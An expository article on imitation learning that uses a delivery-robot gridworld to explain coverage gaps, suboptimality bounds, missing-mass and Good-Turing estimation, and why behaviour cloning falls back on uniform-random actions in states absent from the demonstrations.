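# What imitation policies do in states missing from the demonstrations, and how much return it can cost

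## Learning from demonstrations and the states they leave out

Imitation learning uses recordings of an expert to train a machine to make decisions. Engineers use it for robots, self-driving vehicles and game-playing programs, mostly where a person can demonstrate a task more easily than describe it. The result is a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every situation the machine may encounter. The recordings cover only some of those situations, but the policy has to act in the others too.

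### A delivery robot on fifteen squares

Consider a robot that carries parcels across an office floor of three rows and five columns.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North aisle | | | | | |
| Corridor | start | | cart, sometimes | | desk |
| South aisle | | | | | |

A *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. In this example, it consists of the robot's square and whether a cleaning cart blocks the middle of the corridor. The robot has four *actions*, one for each compass direction. *Transitions* are the rules, possibly random, that determine the next state from the current state and action. Each action moves the robot one square, unless a wall or the cart is in the way, in which case the robot stays in place. When the robot enters the second square of the corridor, there is a one in twenty chance that somebody parks the cart just ahead,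 where it stays for the rest of the run.

A *reward* is a number that scores a step. The robot earns 1 for every step that begins at the desk and 0 for every other step. A run, or *episode*, lasts ten steps. The number of steps in an episode is the *horizon*, written H, and the sum of the rewards is the *return*. This setup is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

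The expert is a person who drives the robot by remote control. When no cart appears, the expert drives straight east, reaches the desk in four moves and earns 1 for each of the six remaining steps, for a return of 6. If the cart appears, the expert takes the north aisle and reaches the desk in six moves, for a return of 4. The expert's expected return, the average over many episodes, is 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 4 = 5.9.

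Suppose the office records ten runs and the cart turns up in none of them. The chance of that is 0.95 to the tenth power, about 60%.

### Behaviour cloning, and the missing reward

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to turn recordings into a policy. It uses supervised learning to train the policy to predict the expert's action from the state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), divides it into four steps. The engineer collects demonstrations, chooses a form for the policy (a neural network, say), and chooses a loss function, which measures how far the policy's actions are from the expert's. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the loss small. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), gives the usual loss for policies that output probabilities as the negative logarithm of the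 probability that the policy assigns to the expert's action, averaged over the data. The robot's floor is small enough that the policy can be a lookup table. The table has five entries, one for each square of the corridor, and every entry is "east".

The recordings list squares and moves but no reward, so they don't show that the desk matters and the north aisle does not. This is deliberate, because people use imitation when a reward is hard to write down. Gao and colleagues give the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Gammelli and colleagues add that an optimiser can exploit a badly designed reward in ways nobody wanted.

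*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this setup. Each step has a reward between 0 and 1 that determines how good the policy is, but the learner never observes it. A program with a reward signal and some trial runs could find the way round the cart by itself, but one with only expert recordings cannot check whether an untried action leads to more reward.

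### Two ways for a state to be missing

A *coverage gap* is a set of states that matter for performance but appear in no demonstration. Gaps arise in two ways, and more demonstrations from the same expert fill only one kind.

The expert meets the cart once in twenty runs on average, but by chance none of the ten recordings includes it. This is a *sampling gap*, and more recordings close it. Recording a hundred runs instead of ten lowers the chance of missing the cart altogether from 60% to 0.6%. Because this expert always makes the same choice in the same state, the lookup table can reproduce the whole detour from a single recording of it.

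The expert never enters the south aisle, with or without the cart, so even a thousand recordings would not include it. The robot can still end up there after one wrong move. We call this a *recovery gap* because the demonstrations don't show the way back. On this floor, the robot can reach a recovery gap only after a sampling gap, meaning a state that the sample missed, because the lookup table copies the expert exactly wherever it has an entry. A neural network can stray even from recorded states, because its predictions there are slightly off. Gammelli and colleagues describe how these small errors accumulate as the robot moves and carry it into states that the demonstrations rarely or never contain. The mismatch between the states in training and the states in use is called *covariate shift*.

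The field first encountered the problem with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1988, when the network was still being trained on simulated roads, Pomerleau warned in *ALVINN* that a network learning from a human driver would also need examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake. His 1991 sequel, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, used software to create these examples by shifting each camera image sideways to make 14 more, as if the van had drifted, and correcting the steering direction to match.

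Current robots still have this problem. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EgoRecovery*, trained robot arms on four tabletop tasks and tested them on each task 20 times from normal starts and 20 times from staged failures. Arms trained on 50 successful robot demonstrations per task succeeded in 37.5% of attempts from normal starts and 0% from failures. Adding 300 recordings of people doing the task successfully raised success from normal starts to 45%, but success from failures stayed at 0%. Adding 50 robot demonstrations of recovery to the original 50 raised success from failures to 52.5%.

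The comparison does not isolate the effect of adding more demonstrations from the same expert, because the 300 extra recordings show human hands instead of the robot's gripper. The staged failures were also of the same kind as those in the recovery demonstrations. Still, these limitations can't easily account for the zero success rates. Ordinary successes did help when combined with recovery data, and the success rate from failures reached 65% with both in the training set.

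Demonstrations from skilled experts leave out even more states. A good driver seldom comes near the limits set by traffic rules, so a model trained on that driver's logs has no examples of approaching one, as *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) points out.

A policy trained without recovery demonstrations may still recover from errors, but the demonstrations do not guarantee it. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) reports that a cloned policy in a driving simulator sometimes steered back from large deviations. Its training data included no recovery demonstrations, and the largest disturbances in the data were starting positions up to 0.25 metres and 3 degrees off. The observation was qualitative, and the paper does not measure a success rate or explain the mechanism.

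### Something always decides

At every step the robot's program has to produce an action. Standing still is a choice with consequences, and so is crashing with an error message. Whatever settles the action in an unvisited state, meaning a state that appears in no demonstration, is the *fallback rule*. (For policies that also depend on the step number, a state counts as unvisited at a given step if no demonstration passes through it at that step.)

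Designers sometimes specify what a policy does in states missing from the demonstrations, but more often they don't. One algorithm that Rajaraman and colleagues analyse copies the expert where it has data and elsewhere chooses each of the A available actions with probability 1/A. Without such a rule, a lookup table may return whichever action comes first in the program's list. A neural network uses the same weights for every input, familiar or not, so after training on ten runs in which the expert only went east, it may well output "east" with the cart directly in front of it.

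The recordings don't determine which rule is right. The robot's floor has 29 states, 15 without the cart and 14 with it. The ten recordings contain five of these states, and the robot has four possible actions in each of the other 24. This means 4 to the power 24, or about 281 trillion, policies match the recordings perfectly, even counting only those that ignore the step number and never randomise. Rajaraman and colleagues observe that all such policies are equally likely given the data, because the probability of a recorded run does not depend on what the expert would have done in states the run never entered. Any reason to prefer one policy has to come from outside the recordings, such as from a map of the floor or another question to the expert.

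### Suboptimality, and four things "worst" can mean

The usual measure of lost return is *suboptimality*, the expert's expected return minus the learned policy's. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, suboptimality is J(expert) − J(learned). Suppose the robot's fallback rule is "east". On the one run in twenty with a cart, the robot pushes against it until time runs out and earns nothing. Its expected return is 0.95 × 6 = 5.7, and its suboptimality is 0.2.

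A worst-case guarantee puts an upper bound on suboptimality, or a lower bound on return, that holds even under bad conditions. The bound means little unless the reader knows which conditions it covers.

The same ten recordings also fit a different floor, where the occasional obstacle is a swing door that opens at a push. There, "east" is the right fallback and a detour wastes time. Since no rule is best on both floors, theorists ask what performance a learning method can guarantee across all environments and experts of a given size. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that for any learner there are an environment and a deterministic expert for which its expected suboptimality is at least a bound that grows with the square of the horizon H, up to a ceiling proportional to H. The environment may be different for each learner, and a particular method can do far better on a particular floor.

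The robot has suboptimality 0.2 if the office's ten recordings missed the cart, and zero if they caught it even once. The average over all possible datasets is about 0.12, which matches neither case. For behaviour cloning from a deterministic expert, Rajaraman and colleagues therefore give two upper bounds that hold in every environment. One limits the average over datasets. The other holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the small chance of an unlucky dataset that the user accepts, and it includes an extra term that grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Lowering δ from one in a hundred to one in a thousand therefore raises the bound fairly little.

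So far the cart has appeared by chance. Suppose instead that a rival courier controls it and gains when the robot is late, but that a two-step delay isn't worth the effort of parking it. The rival would leave the cart to chance against the expert, which loses only two steps, but would park it every time against a robot that gets stuck. The learned policy's return would fall from 5.7 to 0, while the expert would still collect 4 if the rival parked the cart every time. How often a state occurred in the recordings therefore no longer indicates how much it matters.

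At a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing policy alone. The *Nash gap* measures how far the learned policies are from equilibrium, by adding up what each player could gain by switching to a best response against them. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) uses the largest single gain instead of the total. It shows that in some games the learned policies can reproduce every state and action of the experts with exactly the right frequency, so that suboptimality is zero, and still have a Nash gap proportional to the effective length of the game. The gap comes from states that the experts never visited. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) bases its lower bound on the same problem, since a player can steer the game into a state for which the learner has no example of equilibrium play.

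The **worst single episode** differs from all three, and a bound on expected return does not limit how bad it can be. The robot's suboptimality of 0.2 is about 3% of the expert's return, yet one run in twenty delivers nothing. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25.

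They then measured the tail in simulated navigation tasks, for policies trained by reinforcement learning rather than imitation. With constrained policy optimisation, the average cost was 19, within the budget of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Across all the methods and tasks compared, the average cost of the worst tenth was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, though most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average. *RAIL* (2017) had earlier reported that policies trained by generative adversarial imitation learning had more very high-cost episodes than the expert did. This method, popular at the time, trains a policy to match the expert's overall pattern of behaviour.

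A policy can fail because of an unlucky episode or an unlucky training dataset, and the two are easy to confuse because the failure can look the same. Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, illustrate the difference with a retailer who sets orders from last year's sales. After an unusually slow year, the retailer orders too little and runs out of stock in a week of normal demand. The distinction doesn't affect averages, since averaging over episodes and then over datasets gives the overall mean. Tail risk, which measures the worst few per cent of outcomes, doesn't combine this way. Besbes and Rieger prove that averaging the tail risk of each trained policy can understate the tail risk of the whole procedure, including training, even when every action the procedure selects is optimal.

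## How much of the expert's behaviour a dataset misses

The office robot's task has one rare event, the cart. Most tasks have many, and any dataset will contain some of them and miss others. The *missing mass* at a given time step is the probability that the expert is in a state that no recording visits at that step. If the ten office recordings miss the cart, the missing mass is 0 at the first step, because every run begins on the same square, and 0.05 at every later step.

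Missing mass weights each state by how often the expert visits it. A state that the expert meets once in a thousand runs adds at most a thousandth, and the south aisle, where the expert never goes, adds nothing. Missing mass therefore measures sampling gaps and ignores recovery gaps. (The concentrability coefficient, which compares the data with the states that other policies visit, covers those.)

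### The expected missing mass

At a given time step, the expert occupies a particular state with probability p. One recording misses the state at that step with probability 1 − p, so N independent recordings all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If they do, the state adds p to the missing mass. Its expected contribution is therefore p(1 − p)ᴺ, and the expected missing mass is the sum of these contributions over all states. For the cart and ten recordings, it is 0.05 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.03.

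Common states contribute little because the recordings almost always include them, and extremely rare states contribute little because the expert hardly ever needs them. The contribution p(1 − p)ᴺ is largest at p = 1/(N + 1), where its derivative, (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹(1 − (N + 1)p), is zero. With 100 recordings, the states that contribute most are those that come up about once in 101 runs.

At that value of p the contribution equals 1/N times (1 − 1/(N + 1))ᴺ⁺¹. The second factor rises towards 1/e, about 0.37, as N grows but never reaches it, so each state contributes less than 1/(eN), and the expected missing mass over S states is at most S/(eN). Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, prove this bound and show that it is nearly tight, because whenever N is larger than S, some distribution has an expected missing mass of at least 8(S − 1)/(27N). For smaller datasets, where S/(eN)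 can exceed 1, they give the bound e^(−N/S).

Rajaraman and colleagues use the same argument with the constant 4/9 in place of 1/e, so their bound is about a fifth larger but has the same rate. They need to bound the missing mass because a policy that copies a deterministic expert wherever it has data can disagree with the expert only in unvisited states, so it can lose return only by reaching those states.

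### Fifty rare states

Suppose that at some time step the expert can be in any of 51 states. Fifty rare states have probability 1/101 each, and one common state has the remaining 51/101. After 100 recordings, each rare state is missing with probability (100/101)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. On average 18 or 19 of the 50 are missing, and the expected missing mass is 0.18. The general bound for 51 states and 100 recordings is 0.19, so this distribution is close to the worst possible.

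The missing mass is close to the bound only for datasets of about this size. Every further 100 recordings multiply it by 0.37, so it falls exponentially. Keeping it near the bound would require making the rare states rarer as the dataset grows.

| Recordings (N) | Rare states fixed at 1/101 | Rare states reset to 1/(N + 1) | Bound S/(eN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 0.068 | 0.092 | 0.094 |
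| 500 | 0.0034 | 0.037 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

The S/N rate is thus a worst case over distributions, with the distribution chosen separately for each N. Rajaraman and colleagues build their lower bound on suboptimality from the distribution in the third column. Berend and Kontorovich prove that the worst distribution has this shape, with one common state and the others equally rare, once N exceeds roughly S + √(2S). For smaller N, the worst distribution makes all states equally likely.

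For a fixed task with a finite list of states, the missing mass eventually declines exponentially, but this can take a long time to begin if some states are very rare. With infinitely many states, it may never begin. Berend and Kontorovich describe a fixed distribution in which one group of states shares half the probability, a second group of the same size shares a quarter, a third an eighth, and so on. Its missing mass falls no faster than 1/N because, however large N is, some group is just rare enough to be missing. They also show that for any rate of decline, however slow, there are distributions whose missing mass falls more slowly.

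### From the average to a single dataset

A designer usually has one dataset, which may be unluckier than average. Rajaraman and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass averaged over the H steps of an episode is at most

4S/(9N) + 3√S · ln(H/δ)/N.

The first term is the bound on the mean, and the second allows for an unlucky set of demonstrations. The proof bounds the missing mass at each step separately and allows each of these bounds to fail with probability δ/H.

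The allowance is larger than necessary. With 51 states, ten steps, 1,000 recordings and δ = 5%, the first term is 0.02 and the second is 0.11. The second stays larger until there are about 1,300 states. With only 100 recordings, the total exceeds 1 and the bound is useless. An inequality from McAllester and Ortiz, quoted by Berend and Kontorovich, does better here. Under it, the chance that the missing mass at one step differs from its mean by ε or more is at most 2e^(−Nε²), so with 100 recordings the difference is below 0.2 in at least 95% of datasets. In the example with 50 rare states, the actual spread is much smaller, with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

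### Estimating the gap from the data alone

All of these formulas require the number of states or their probabilities, and a designer may know neither. The Good-Turing estimate needs only the recordings. It divides the number of states that appear exactly once at a given time step by the number of recordings.

Here is what 100 recordings of the distribution with 50 rare states might contain.

| Times a state appears | Number of such states | Recordings they account for |
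|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |

Nineteen states appear once, so the estimated missing mass is 19/100 = 0.19. The true missing mass is 18/101, or about 0.18, because 18 rare states are absent from the dataset, though the designer cannot see this.

The Good-Turing estimate works because setting one recording aside and looking for its state in the others imitates drawing a new state and looking for it in the data. The state is missing from the others exactly when it appears once in the full dataset, so averaging over all the recordings gives the fraction whose state appears only once, which is the Good-Turing estimate.

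Alan Turing developed the method while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Part of each key was a three-letter sequence that an operator picked from a book, and some pages fell open more easily than others. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current sequence had come up before. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953. *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (McAllester and Schapire, 2000) gave the first confidence intervals and showed that the estimate is too high on average, by at most 1/N.

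Their guaranteed upper limit on the missing mass is the estimate plus about 4.6 × √(ln(3/δ)/N). At 95% confidence this adds 0.09 with 10,000 recordings and 0.92 with 100, which is too much to be useful. Typical errors are far smaller. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017; a different Rajaraman) show in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* that the estimate's worst mean squared error over all distributions is between 0.608/N and 0.618/N, ignoring terms that shrink faster than 1/N. With 100 recordings, the typical error is therefore 0.08 at worst, and their formula gives 0.06 for the 50 rare states. No other estimator can bring that worst case below about 0.05.

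An error of 0.05 matters a lot when the missing mass is itself about 0.05, as it is in the office. If the ten recordings miss the cart, no state appears exactly once at the second step, so the Good-Turing estimate is 0 while the missing mass is 0.05. If the cart appears in exactly one recording, the estimate is 0.1 and the missing mass is 0. The estimate is nearly right on average over datasets but wrong in these two cases, which are the most likely. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator of the missing mass has a small relative error for every distribution. A Good-Turing estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a rare hazard is absent.

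### Successive states are not independent

The Good-Turing estimate assumes independent observations. Separate recordings are usually independent, but successive states within one recording are not, because a robot is normally close to where it was a moment ago. Applying the estimate separately at each time step avoids the problem, because each recording then contributes only one observation to each estimate.

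Pooling all the steps can make the Good-Turing estimate far too low. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, consider a process that usually stays where it is and jumps to a random state with some small probability. With 10,000 equally likely states and a 1% chance of a jump at each step, a 1,000-step record contains about 11 different states and misses 99.9% of the probability. But the process usually stays in a state for many steps, so hardly any state appears exactly once, and the expected Good-Turing estimate is below 1%.

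Their remedy is to set aside a window of neighbouring steps with each observation and check whether the observed state appears in the rest of the record. The window has to be longer than the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the process's state barely depends on where it started. The mean squared error is then on the order of the mixing time divided by the length of the record, up to a logarithmic factor, regardless of the number of states. The method estimates how much of the long-run distribution a single continuous record misses, so it suits data from a robot that runs for days better than a collection of short episodes.

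Earlier, Skorski (2020), in *Missing Mass in Markov Chains*, proved the first exponential bounds on how far the missing mass of a Markov chain strays from its mean. The usual proofs for independent draws don't work for Markov chains, so Skorski used the time the chain takes to first reach a given set of states.

### When no state ever repeats

Joint angles and camera images vary continuously, so the same reading practically never occurs twice. Every recorded state then appears exactly once, and the Good-Turing estimate and the missing mass are both 1. These values are correct but uninformative, because a policy trained with a cup at one position can probably handle it a millimetre to the left.

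The natural fix is to choose a distance r and count a state as covered if it is within r of a recorded one. Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, extends the Good-Turing estimate to this definition. The estimate becomes the share of recorded states that are farther than r from every other recorded state. If the N recorded states are independent, its typical error is at most √(7/N), or about 0.03 with 10,000 states, in any number of dimensions.

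The estimate may work in high dimensions, but good coverage requires many more samples. Berend and Kontorovich replace the number of states in their bound with the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the space. For an arm with seven joints, dividing each joint's range into ten intervals gives ten million cells, and the corresponding bound on the missing mass stays above 1 until there are 3.7 million independent samples. Real movements occupy a small part of that space, so coverage may be much better than the bound implies.

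High dimensions also make it hard to predict how much the next dataset will cover. In Maurer's example, most draws are points spread over the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all of them farther than r from one another, but there is a small chance of drawing the centre, which is within r of every point. A dataset covers everything if it includes the centre and almost nothing otherwise. The estimate shows which kind of dataset a designer has, but no method can reliably estimate the average coverage over datasets of that size.

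Choosing how to measure the distance between states is harder. Two images of the same corridor in morning and evening light can differ in every pixel and call for the same action. An obstacle that opens when pushed may look almost exactly like one that doesn't. A useful measure would put two states close together when the policy can treat them alike, but the recordings don't show which states those are.

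### What robotics studies count instead

Roboticists mostly avoid the question by counting the conditions in the training data, such as rooms and objects, and testing the policy in conditions they held back. Several recent studies follow the design of *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). The researchers used a hand-held gripper to demonstrate two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. They recorded 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, each with its own object. They trained policies on between 1 and 32 of these environment-object pairs and tested them in eight new environments, with two new objects in each and five trials per object or environment. Testers scored each stage of the task, and the researchers scaled the scores so that a perfect run earned 1.

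The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power of the number of pairs. More demonstrations of the same pairs stopped helping at about 50 per pair, or about 400, 800 and 1,600 in total for policies trained on 8, 16 and 32 pairs. The team confirmed the recipe on two more tasks, and success rates across all four tasks ranged from 85% to 92.5%.

The power law is based on six data points per task. Extrapolated far beyond them, it predicts that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs, 37 times as many as the team had. That score would cut the remaining shortfall to about a seventh. The team did not test this prediction.

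Every test environment was new, so by a strict count the data covered none of them, yet the policies mostly succeeded. These scores therefore don't estimate missing mass. They also depend on the model as much as on the data. On the pouring task, a policy scored 0.90 when its vision network had been pretrained on other images, and 0.03 when a network of the same size was trained from scratch on the same demonstrations.

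Later studies have repeated or extended the design. *RoboPocket* (2026) used it to test a phone-based data collection system, with 32 environments and 47 mouse and mouse pad pairs. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) applied it to tasks where a box in the image marks the object to handle, and varied the number of marked objects. In *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026), the success rate in unseen rooms rose from 44.2% after training in two rooms to 57.4% after training in eight. Adding objects helped less beyond about 75, and varying rooms and objects together helped more than varying either alone.

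Training on more variety of one kind may do little to help a policy handle another kind. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) increased the number of training scenes while keeping a single object. Performance in unseen scenes improved by 36.5 percentage points with one training method and 31 with another. On unseen objects, both methods fell below the performance of the policy they started from, and only one recovered as the number of scenes grew. These policies also learned from trial and error, so the figures may not carry over to pure imitation. They do suggest that a single measure of diversity can fail to show that a dataset lacks one kind of variety.

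According to the survey *Physical AI*, the wider literature supports consistent gains from varied environments, objects and robot bodies, but controlled studies are rare and no universal exponent has emerged. No one has yet established a reliable link between a policy's prediction error and its success when it runs, which makes it hard to judge coverage without testing the robot.

Counts of rooms and objects also don't measure how people performed the task. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats breadth (success in new settings) and precision within a task as largely independent. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) measures variety in the shapes of the demonstrated movements and reports that more variety helps up to a point and then hurts.

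## Choosing uniformly at random where there is no data

The standard fallback rule for unvisited states is to choose each of the A available actions with probability 1/A. Theorists analysed this rule in 2020 and were still using it in 2025. It is sensible when nothing distinguishes the actions, but it is a poor choice when the safe actions are known.

### Copy the frequencies, otherwise draw at random

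Rajaraman and colleagues call their version of the rule MIMIC-EMP, because it mimics the expert's empirical behaviour. At a given time step, let n(s) be the number of recordings that are in state s, and n(s, a) the number in which the expert then chose action a. The policy is

π(a | s) = n(s, a)/n(s) if n(s) > 0,

π(a | s) = 1/A if n(s) = 0.

The office expert always takes the same action in a given state, so every observed frequency is 0 or 1 and the first line copies the expert's action. A different expert might go round the cart by either aisle. If four recordings contain the cart and this expert went north in three and south in one, the policy goes north 75% of the time and south 25%. If no recording contains the cart, the policy picks each of the four directions with probability 25%, including the ones that run into the cart and lead back to the start.

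MIMIC-EMP works whether or not the expert randomises. In every environment, its expected suboptimality is within a factor of about log N of the best guarantee any learner can achieve from N demonstrations.

### Why the recordings cannot break the tie

The probability of a recorded run is a product. It contains the chance of the starting state, the chance of each transition, and the probability that the policy gives to each recorded action. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy. Taking logarithms and adding up over the dataset leaves, apart from a constant,

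Σ n(s, a) ln π(a | s),

with the sum running over states, actions and time steps. Behaviour cloning makes this sum as large as possible. With three moves north and one south, the relevant part is 3 ln p + ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of going north, and it is largest at p = 3/4, the observed frequency. In an unvisited state n(s, a) is 0 for every action, so the state adds nothing to the sum whatever the policy does there.

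This is why the 281 trillion policies that match the office recordings are all equally likely given the data. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) gives its formula for the lookup-table case only as what the optimal solution "could be". The choice of 1/A therefore needs a separate justification.

### Even odds over all experts

One way to break the tie is to assume that, before seeing any data, the learner considers every deterministic policy equally likely to be the expert's. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the learner can then rule out the policies that contradict a recording, and that all the others remain equally likely. Of the 281 trillion policies that fit the office recordings, exactly a quarter send the robot in each direction when the cart is in front of it. Their average, the posterior mean, therefore gives each direction probability 1/4,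 which is the uniform fallback.

The conclusion depends on odd starting beliefs, which imply that the expert's choice in one state carries no information about any other state. After ten runs in which the expert always drove east, the learner still assigns a probability of 1/4 to "east" in the north aisle, although anyone who had watched the runs would guess higher and would usually be right. The beliefs also depend on how the programmer lists the actions. Adding four diagonal moves would cut the probability of each direction to 1/8, even though the expert hasn't changed.

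Someone who believes that all four directions are equally likely to be the expert's still has no strong reason to act at random. A robot that always drives east matches the expert a quarter of the time, as often as one that picks a direction uniformly at random. The uniform distribution is better only as a forecast of the expert's action. Under the logarithmic loss used in cloning, its expected loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, whereas a rule that gives any action probability zero has an infinite expected loss, because the expert might take that action.

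### An adversary who picks the expert's action

Drawing the action at random does have an advantage in the worst case. Let q(a) be the probability that the fallback rule chooses action a, and suppose an adversary chooses the expert's action knowing q but not the outcome of the draw.

The A probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/A, and the adversary picks that action.

Only the uniform rule makes the smallest probability equal to 1/A, so no other rule guarantees as high a chance of a match.

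Choosing uniformly at random among A actions guarantees a 1/A chance of taking the right one, while a rule that always takes the same action can have a zero chance. But 1/A is only 25% with four directions and 1% with a hundred steering angles, and the chances multiply when a task needs several right choices in a row.

In the office example, choosing uniformly at random can earn very little return. If the ten recordings missed the cart, all 14 states with a cart are unvisited, and a robot with the uniform fallback moves at random once the cart appears. Four routes reach the desk from there in the minimum of five moves, so the chance of taking one of them is 4/4⁵, or 1 in 256. Slower routes help a little, but the robot also tends to wander off the desk again. Its expected return in an episode with a cart is about 0.04, compared with 4 for the expert and 0 for a robot that keeps pushing east.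 The uniform rule reduces the suboptimality over all episodes from 0.2 to 0.198.

The argument also assumes that the adversary controls only the expert's action. An opponent in a game can also choose which states the robot gets into, which makes the problem harder.

### A convention that the proofs do not use

A third reason for the rule is convenience. A policy that is undefined in some states has no expected return, so a theorist has to define it there before proving anything about it. The uniform rule is the only one that treats all actions alike, so it doesn't depend on how they are numbered.

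To bound the suboptimality of MIMIC-EMP, Rajaraman and colleagues treat every episode in which the policy reaches an unvisited state as if it earned nothing. Any other fallback rule fixed in advance, such as "always east", would therefore have the same guarantee. The guarantee comes from copying the expert in visited states, so it is no reason to prefer choosing at random elsewhere.

### When one action is catastrophic

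Suppose that the south aisle runs along an open staircase, and that driving south from any of its squares sends the robot down the stairs. The expert never goes there, so all these squares are unvisited. A uniform draw avoids the stairs with probability 1 − 1/A. After k visits to such squares, the chance of at least one fall is

1 − (1 − 1/A)ᵏ.

With A = 4 and k = 5, this is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. A robot that always drives north in the south aisle never falls.

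The risk accumulates because the robot draws a new action on every visit. It could instead draw an action once for each square and repeat it on later visits. Its risk would then be 25% if all five visits were to the same square, but still 76% if they were to five different squares.

Suppose one of A actions is right and worth 1, one is catastrophic and worth −C, and the rest are worth 0. Choosing uniformly at random is then worth (1 − C)/A on average, which is negative whenever C is greater than 1. A harmless action worth 0 is therefore better even if the catastrophe loses only slightly more than the right action gains.

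The designer has to know which action is harmless, and can't learn this from the recordings. An expert who never enters the south aisle may be avoiding a staircase or just taking the shorter route. But this knowledge is often easy to get. A floor plan would show the staircase, and many machines have a brake.

### When any fixed action can be wrong

The worst case excludes this kind of knowledge. Rajaraman and colleagues prove their lower bound with a family of environments in which every state but one has a single right action, the expert's. That action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a new state drawn at random. Any other action leads to a dead end, where the learner earns nothing for the rest of the episode. The expert's action in each state is drawn at random from the A possible actions.

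No action is safe in every environment of this family. If a robot always drives east in unvisited states, for example, there is an environment where east is wrong in all of them. A robot that chooses uniformly at random in unvisited states survives the first one with probability 1/A in every environment of the family.

This advantage disappears when losses are averaged over the family. If τ is the first step at which the learner meets an unvisited state, any learner loses at least (1 − 1/A)(H − τ) on average. With four actions and five steps left, the loss is at least 3.75 out of 5. Choosing at random protects the learner against being wrong everywhere at once, but does not make it right more often. That protection is worth having if the designer knows nothing about the actions. In the aisle with the staircase, choosing at random loses far more return than the protection saves.

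### One recording can exclude more than none

In a state with no recordings, MIMIC-EMP assigns every action probability 1/A. After a single recording, it assigns the recorded action probability 1, even though one observation is weak evidence that the expert never does anything else there.

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, study how this affects a policy that is meant to improve later through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. Engineers often train robots this way, first by cloning and then by reinforcement learning. The second stage usually starts by running the cloned policy and learning from the outcomes, so an action that the cloned policy never takes may never be tried.

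Their example has one state, one step and three actions. The expert takes the first action with probability 1 − 4ε and each of the others with probability 2ε. The first action earns nothing and one of the other two earns 1, but the learner doesn't know which. With ε = 0.01 and five recordings, the chance that all five show the first action is 0.96⁵, or 82%. In that case the cloned policy takes only the first action and earns nothing, while the expert earns 0.02 on average. Running the cloned policy a million times would not show which action earns 1, because it never tries the other two. Whatever the learner concludes from those runs, there is a version of the problem in which its expected return is at least 0.5 below the best possible.

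To measure the problem, Wagenmaker and colleagues define *demonstrator action coverage*. A policy π has coverage γ if, in every state and at every step, it gives each action at least γ times the probability that the expert gives it:

π(a | s) ≥ γ · π_expert(a | s).

A policy with coverage γ may need 1/γ times as many draws as the expert to produce a given expert action. In the example, the cloned policy has coverage 0. The uniform fallback has coverage of at least 1/A in the states where it applies, since no expert probability exceeds 1. A cloned policy can therefore have lower coverage in a state with one recording than in a state with none.

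### Adding one to every count

The Bayesian argument for the uniform rule suggests a remedy. If the expert may randomise, and the learner starts out considering every probability distribution over actions equally likely, the posterior mean is

(n(s, a) + 1)/(n(s) + A).

The formula adds one to the learner's count of each action. In an unvisited state, it gives every action probability 1/A, so the uniform fallback is a special case. As recordings of a state accumulate, the probabilities approach the observed frequencies. The following example has four actions and an expert that always goes east.

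| Recordings of the state | "East", cloning | "East", add-one rule | Each other direction, cloning | Each other direction, add-one rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.01 |

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) derives the same formula without a prior. It adds a penalty to the cloning loss equal to the sum of ln(1/π(a | s)) over all states and actions. This has the same effect as adding one invented observation of every action in every state. In unvisited states, where the cloning loss is the same for every action distribution, the penalty makes the uniform distribution the only optimum.

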